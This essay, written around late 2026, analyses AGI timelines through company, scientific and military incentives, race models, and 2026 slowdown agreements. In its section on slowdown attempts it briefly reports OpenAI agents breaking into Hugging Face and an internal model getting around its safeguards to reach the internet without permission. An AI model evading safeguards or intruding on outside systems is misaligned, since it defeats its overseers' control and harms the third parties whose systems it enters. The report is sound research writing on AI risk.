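It doesn't follow that the dates are wrong. If a chief executive would forecast AGI by 2028 whether or not he believed it, his forecast is no evidence either way, and a listener should keep whatever estimate she had before. Moving it later just because he has something to sell would be a mistake. (Company leaders' recent short-term forecasts were in fact only slightly too optimistic, according to Todd.)

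Leaders' financial decisions are better evidence of what they believe than their predictions are. Anthropic's seven founders sold about $1.9 billion of shares in November, a little over 1% of their holdings, and kept shares worth nearly $150 billion. Founders who privately thought the company was overvalued would have had a strong reason to sell more, although large sales by founders can also scare off other buyers. The contracts for computing power also suggest confidence, but they are weaker evidence because much of the money at risk belongs to shareholders.

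Raising money can also make a company's statements more cautious. Shareholders can sue over false claims in a prospectus, so lawyers prefer modest claims. thezvi complains that Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company in its filing and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Long lists of risks are routine in such filings and protect the company in court, so the warning is weak evidence of what its leaders believe, though it is hard to explain as an attempt to raise the share price.

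## The scientific incentives and the builders' own beliefs

Many of the people building AGI wanted to do so long before there was any money in it. Some hoped for a machine that could do science and so speed up every other kind of progress. Others thought someone would build AGI anyway, and wanted it to be built by people who would be careful.

### The last invention

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the scientific case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good therefore called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

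This argument requires a fairly general machine. A program that only plays chess can't design its successor, however well it plays.

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 on a similar idea. Its stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use that to solve everything else. OpenAI's founders put more weight on who would benefit. In *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) they wrote that they wanted to advance digital intelligence for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Science is still part of the company's case for its work, and *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), also from OpenAI, names helping scientists advance research and technology as a major goal.

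### If ideas are getting harder to find

Economists have a version of Good's argument that doesn't need an intelligence explosion. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb start from a simple equation:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. To keep growth steady, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years, which gets difficult once its population stops growing.

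AI researchers could remove that limit, because a company can copy them as fast as it can buy chips. But a single large increase in their number wouldn't sustain faster growth. Suppose AI multiplied the research workforce by ten, and growth rose tenfold. Researchers would then use up the easier ideas ten times as fast, and research productivity would halve every 16 months instead of every 13 years. To keep up the new pace, the AI workforce would have to double every 16 months. The computing power used in the largest training runs has recently doubled about every six months, so the workforce could grow that fast for a while if funding continues.

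The calculation also assumes that AI can do every part of research. If it can't, the slowest remaining part, such as a clinical trial, limits how fast the research can go.

### What a specialised system can do

DeepMind's most celebrated scientific result came from AlphaFold, a system that is nothing like AGI. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Determining a shape used to take months or years of laboratory work. In 2020 AlphaFold's predictions came close to the accuracy of experiments, and DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

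But few scientific problems suit this approach as well as predicting protein structures. The question was precise, a computer could score the answers, and DeepMind could train on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over half a century. In most fields researchers don't have a comparable collection of data, and in many they don't yet know the right question. A general system could in principle read the literature, choose a question and use tools like AlphaFold to answer it.

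### What general models did in mathematics

General models gave this hope its first serious test in 2026, mostly in mathematics. Several of their results concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. This was their status at the start of December:

| Result | Announced | Computer check | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | OpenAI published a Lean proof | Why the paper and the Lean proof differ; Clay's review |
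| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | About 42% of main results have a Lean proof | Most of the other results |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean proof matches the claim | Whether the claim meets Clay's terms |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Two Lean organisations certified the proof | A complete readable account; Clay's decision |
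| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November | Incomplete, because the first release lacked a data file | Whether the proof is correct |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth. According to OpenAI's proof, it doesn't always, because a smooth force can accelerate a fluid from rest to infinite speed in a finite time. Todd notes that almost no forecaster expected AI to solve such a problem so soon.

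On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that were still open. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, the agents had a proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

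How much credit AI deserves is disputed. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper describes the proof as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also worked with Alpöge on closely related problems for nearly a year, and they kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied seeing their work before they released it. At first, it said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. After its own investigation, it ruled out any influence from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Researchers who aren't convinced may keep their unpublished ideas out of AI tools.

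The proof is probably sound. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". In October a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

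OpenAI's 722 manuscripts cover 372 problems, and their quality varies much more. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs may contain serious errors. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also calls on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The company says there are thousands, which suggests a success rate below one in five, though even that would be remarkable for open research problems.

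The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. Reading the results will take far longer. If an expert needed two weeks to check each manuscript, one person would need nearly thirty years to check them all. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the collection but couldn't understand the paper. Somebody has to explain AI's discoveries before other scientists can build on them, so AI will raise research productivity by much less than it raises the number of new results.

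The Riemann proof shows that AI can also help explain proofs. Alpöge said on 23 November that the 250,000-page written version had been a joke but the 17 million lines of code were real, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Two days later, his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked this version and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He was also writing an account for human readers with help from three AI systems, and his draft had reached 265 pages but still had gaps.

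Clay hasn't decided whether Alpöge can have the prize. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Clay's president told the BBC the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to have won general acceptance.

Alpöge's note on the proof provides some of the best evidence for wanting a general system. The proof led into a branch of number theory in which he says he has "little mastery", and Claude did much of the work there. A mathematician would normally need years of study or the right collaborator to combine such fields. However, these fields are all within mathematics, where a computer can reject every wrong step.

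The importance of a proof can be disputed even when the proof is valid, as the Yang–Mills result shows. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces, and the Clay problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only that it exists. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped to write the problem, calls the proof a "very important milestone". But according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (Woit, 2026), the official problem statement excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit adds that the publicity may help OpenAI's share sale. The company's scientific and commercial motives are hard to separate here, since a famous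 theorem also impresses investors.

### Beyond mathematics

No program can check a discovery in experimental science the way Lean checks a mathematical proof, so researchers have to repeat the experiments. Repeating them can't show how much of an idea came from an AI system and how much from the scientists who used it. Determining that would require the full record of what the scientists told the system.

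The US government is already backing AI across the sciences. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order requires the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' computers and data into one platform, train scientific models on it, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. If research productivity halves every 13 years, it falls by about 40% in a decade, so even doubling it would do little more than offset the decline.

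The order doesn't make AGI a goal, and many of the models it describes sound more like AlphaFold than AGI. But in December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so companies trying to build AGI are now partners in a national science programme.

### If somebody will build it anyway

Some founders started AI companies because they were afraid of AI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later he told Elon Musk in an email that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". By December the two had launched OpenAI with several others.

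This argument has three premises: somebody will build AGI, the outcome depends heavily on who builds it first, and the builder making the argument would be more careful than the others. OpenAI's 2018 charter adds that the company has to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, because arguing for safety from outside wouldn't be enough. Anthropic gives much the same reason for existing. It calls its work a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier.

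The third premise depends on trust, and the founders had little. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he accuses of abandoning its founding purpose, has made many of the founders' early emails public. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In September 2017, during talks about turning OpenAI into a company, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email, Sutskever asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

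Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

Critics reply that this reasoning creates the race it fears. DeepMind had few serious rivals in 2010. By 2024 at least four more companies were trying to build AGI or superintelligence, and their founders had all come from OpenAI or helped to start it. A careful newcomer can make the world more dangerous even if it really is careful. Suppose a careless developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one 10%, and the newcomer raises the chance that somebody careful wins from 30% to 50%:

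without the newcomer: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

with the newcomer: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%

The newcomer has reduced the risk by two points. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds three points to each developer's risk, the total rises to 18%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the people who estimate them usually want to start the company themselves. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found a similar danger in a formal model of races between developers.

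The first premise is also open to doubt. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace points out that people have held back other technologies with obvious attractions, including human cloning and some genetic engineering. The builders can answer that far more money is at stake in AI, and that a company that stopped alone would leave the field to its rivals. These are fair reasons for an existing company to continue, but weaker reasons to found a new one.

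These beliefs affect timelines because they can keep people working on AGI even when it looks unprofitable. They also make forecasts that AGI will arrive soon partly self-fulfilling, because someone who expects a careless rival to build it in two years has more reason to hurry than someone who expects it in thirty. Even warnings about AGI can speed up its development. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, despite his warnings, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

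## The military incentives and whether the race can be slowed

OpenAI's founders reasoned that somebody would build AGI anyway and that it should not be Google. Governments reason about each other in the same way, and politicians and company leaders often cite a foreign rival as their reason for not slowing down. Military funding could also keep AGI research going if investors lost interest.

### What armed forces want from AI

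Most of what armed forces want doesn't require AGI. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to find objects in drone footage, and the system that grew out of it now helps officers choose targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 soldiers using it could match the work of a targeting staff that numbered roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Armed forces also want faster planning, because a commander who can compare ten plans in an hour can act before the enemy is ready.

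AI already does much of the work in cyber operations. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. The model did 80–90% of the work, and the attempts succeeded in a few cases.

Autonomous weapons are useful because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that steers itself doesn't need the link. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't rule out a weapon that picks its own target. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for research at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories.

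AGI might give one country a sudden lead in all of these at once. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND describe one such case, a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't strike back. They treat it as one possibility among several. But a defence ministry, like the investor in the earlier worked example, may think a small chance of so large a gain or loss justifies heavy spending.

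### What the United States plans

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the most explicit official call for a race to AGI. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. It also recommended multi-year contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies.

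*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A government that races avoids limiting its own developers and tries to slow down those in other countries. Such a policy assumes, among other things, that somebody else is racing or soon will be. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had shown little evidence that this was true of China.

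The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, aims for "global dominance" in AI rather than AGI as such. Its measures concern data centres, exports of American systems and wider use of AI in government, including the armed forces. It would also give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency.

The Pentagon's AI strategy followed in January 2026. Its seven main projects include Swarm Forge, which tests new ways of fighting with AI; Agent Network, which uses AI agents for battle planning; and Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours. The department wants the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. The strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It isn't clear whether "alignment" here means that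 AI does what people intend or that offices agree on a plan.

Under these plans, the government is more an impatient customer than a builder of AGI, but it can still weaken a company's safeguards. The strategy calls for contracts that allow "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

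### Whether China is racing for AGI

China's published plans focus mostly on using AI widely. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be oriented towards applications. China's 2019 defence white paper describes "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, but an army can pursue that with many specialised systems, without AGI.

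There is also evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong* AI, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long said that AGI is his goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and would be only a step towards superintelligence.

It seems most likely that the Chinese state wants AI used throughout the economy, while some Chinese companies want to build AGI. Outsiders can't rule out a secret state AGI programme, but it would need a large share of the country's scarce advanced chips. The difference between the state's aims and the companies' may not last. If Beijing came to believe that AGI was near, it could direct money and chips to those companies within months, and American talk of a race gives it a reason to do so.

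American leaders could also be afraid to stop even if China isn't racing. Amodei wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to preserve its lead by restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. If AI takes over AI research, chips will matter even more, because a country with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many artificial researchers.

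The policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which is well below the best but much better than the rules had allowed. On 16 November 2026 his administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that suppliers now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. That same week Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

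Export controls on chips can slow a rival, but they also give it a reason to produce its own chips and make it less willing to cooperate. A model of the race gives a rough idea of when the delay is worth these drawbacks.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

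A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that μ is 2, that two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, and that each knows the other's. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the follower can just overtake it by choosing s − 0.4. The follower compares two expected results:

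overtake: s − 0.4

let the leader win: (1 − e) × s

The follower gains nothing from overtaking as long as the leader's safety level, s, is no more than 0.4 ÷ e, where e measures hostility. If e is 1, the leader can go no higher than 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If e is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. The leader is more careful when its lead is bigger or hostility is lower.

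The risk also depends on what the teams know. If the same two teams, with an enmity of 1, each know only their own capability, the leader doesn't know how close its rival is, and its best choice becomes a safety of 0.7, for a risk of 30%. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety, because cutting corners would improve their odds of winning too little to be worth the danger.

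Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, with μ still 2 and e still 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, since each has less chance of winning safely and so less to lose by cutting corners. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four opponents than one.

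Knowing a rival's capability can also make a race safer. A leader with a capability of 1.9 can take every precaution if it knows its rival has 0.4, but accepts a 5% risk if it doesn't.

In this model, export controls can make a race safer by widening the leader's lead, or more dangerous by raising enmity. If they widen the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to about 0.63, and the risk of disaster nearly doubles, from 20% to 37.5%. A longer lead therefore isn't enough to make a race safer. Nobody has measured these quantities for the United States and China, so the model can't show whether the controls do more good than harm.

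### Whether fear of disaster would stop a race

In the Armstrong model, no team can sign an agreement or inspect another's work. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also notes that disaster hurts every team equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because they are afraid of coming second. By contrast, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

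An invented example shows how both could happen. Two countries can race or wait. Winning safely is worth 100 to a country, losing to a successful rival is worth −50, and a disaster is worth −1,000. Any race has a 10% risk of disaster, and if both countries race, each is equally likely to win. A country's expected results are:

| | The rival races | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| It races | −77.5 | −10 |
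| It waits | −145 | 0 |

Each country does better by doing what its rival does, whether that is waiting or racing. If the rival races, racing is better than waiting by 67.5 points. That figure would be the same if the disaster were a hundred times as bad, because the country that waits suffers the disaster too. Two governments that both want to wait could still race if neither could check what the other was doing.

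The result also depends on how dangerous leaders think AGI is. If they scored the disaster at only −500, a country that raced alone could expect to gain 40 points, and racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. An agreement would then need penalties as well as inspections.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to restrain a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). (Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta.) They think a Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke China instead of securing a lead. They expect a state that sees a rival about to gain control of superintelligence to sabotage the project, first by spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Since each side knows this, the threat should deter both from trying to gain that control. They call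 this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Critics doubt that the threat would be as stable as the nuclear one. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first if it judges that a rival is getting too close. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could easily miss a rival's progress or see a threat that wasn't there.

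METR's experience at Anthropic supports Arnold. Even with access to internal data, its researchers could only narrow the company's speed-up to between 1.3 and 3 times. A foreign intelligence service would know less and have more reason to assume the worst. Automated research would make a rival's progress even harder to judge, because better software can bring sudden gains without any new buildings that satellites could photograph. The threat of sabotage is probably real, but it seems as likely to start a war as to prevent one.

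### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause for six months, and none of the leading companies did. Anthropic promised that year to stop training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer commits it to pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. The Armstrong model predicts this behaviour, since only a team with a clear lead can be careful without falling behind.

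OpenAI has twice paused work on its models after accidents. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and in August it suspended part of its training for two weeks. In September an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating most of its strongest models, which OpenAI says puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

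On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing AI development before the next accident. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that even "an extra year or two" could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. He linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with the same aim. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

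The endorsements didn't commit anyone to a particular speed. KSL notes that METR was in the middle of its study at the time. METR later reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

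On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

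UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* says that some of the lost time will be made up later, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others will follow, including some who lead capabilities work.

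Amodei now wants a law, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. It would let regulators block training or release, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, with exceptions for safety work. He prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power but would leave an agency to set them.

OpenAI answered within hours. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these limits would rise as safety methods improved. UA.News notes that the proposal doesn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

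Critics attack these plans from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the biggest companies would help write the rules and nobody would control the regulator. Congressman Greg Casar says slowing down isn't enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that this draws others into the race.

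An agreement between companies to slow down might also break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The year's events show that companies will accept delays of weeks when they are frightened or comfortably ahead, but none has yet given up its place in the race.

### Washington and Beijing

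In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese State Council calls them the AI Dialogue. The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind.

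Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they would keep competing. Sharing test methods avoids the danger in the Armstrong model, because a rival learns how to be careful without learning who is ahead.

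Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's ministries, meanwhile, protested against the new chip rule. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

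That agreement covers more than the one Joe Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is vaguer, since an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour would still count as "involved". Neither agreement limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among their unresolved disputes.

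### How far a slowdown would move the forecasts

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows down by much, and Anthropic's six-week delay hardly breaks that condition. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also dismisses the 14-day wait, and assumes for the sake of argument that it takes six more generations of Claude to get from the start of recursive self-improvement to a dangerous level of ability. The next table gives the total waiting time for six generations and for two, which might be enough to reach SAR.

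| Wait after each model | Two generations | Six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 60 days (low end of Amodei's proposed law) | 4 months | 12 months |
| 90 days (high end) | 6 months | 18 months |

The real delays would be shorter, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. If using it made them only a fifth slower, a 90-day wait would set them back 18 days, and six such waits about three and a half months. But a regulator could extend the wait, and blocking a training run altogether would delay them much more.

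Slowing the work itself would have a larger effect. METR estimates that Anthropic now works 1.9 times as fast as it did before October 2025. If SAR is nine months away at the present pace, returning to the earlier pace would make it about seventeen months away, moving its arrival from the autumn of 2027 to the spring of 2028.

But a company that slows down alone can delay the first SAR anywhere by only about the length of its lead, which for American companies is rarely more than a few months. By the same reasoning, an American law could delay it by roughly six to twelve months before a Chinese developer caught up. The delay might be longer, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy. Delaying it further would require China's agreement and a way to verify compliance, and the dialogue has produced neither.

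The measures adopted by early December justify shifting forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2028 by weeks. A reader who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a binding American slowdown during 2027 will push SAR into 2028 should cut their probability of SAR in 2027 by a fifth. A year's delay makes little difference to a median of 2042 or 2050, which is already uncertain by decades. A permanent ban of the kind Casar and Sanders want would change every forecast, but only if other countries adopted it too.

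The rivalry could also delay AGI without anybody choosing to slow down. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war or blockade there would cut off the supply of new chips to both American and Chinese developers. Forecasts that extend the growth of computing power into the 2030s assume that this won't happen.

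## How forecasts made before 2021 have fared

Several founders of AI research wrongly expected machines to match people by about 1980. Sceptics often cite this as a reason to distrust today's forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, but many researchers of the time never shared the founders' expectation, and later forecasters who extrapolated computing power at least predicted the hardware correctly.

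### The famous early predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, told a meeting of operations researchers what he expected computers to do within ten years. Simon (1998) recalled in an email that he and his colleague Allen Newell published the predictions in 1958. Computers could already design small electric motors, compose music and play "a pretty fair game of checkers", according to a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

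| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics value | In the 1990s some listeners took a program's pieces for Bach's, but critics disagreed about their worth |
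| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | Most still don't |

None of the four came true on time. The first two took about forty years instead of ten, and not everyone would call the Robbins conjecture important.

Chess also turned out to be a poor guide to general ability. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes a history of the field on this point. The first AI researchers believed that a program that played great chess would capture the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

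Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines are also able to do. Simon's machines might have been too expensive to count as HLMI, but they would have met several of today's other definitions of AGI. Nothing close to them existed by 1980 or 1985, the deadlines implied by the two dates.

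I. J. Good, who described the "last invention", kept revising his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was fifteen years later than his central estimate in 1959.

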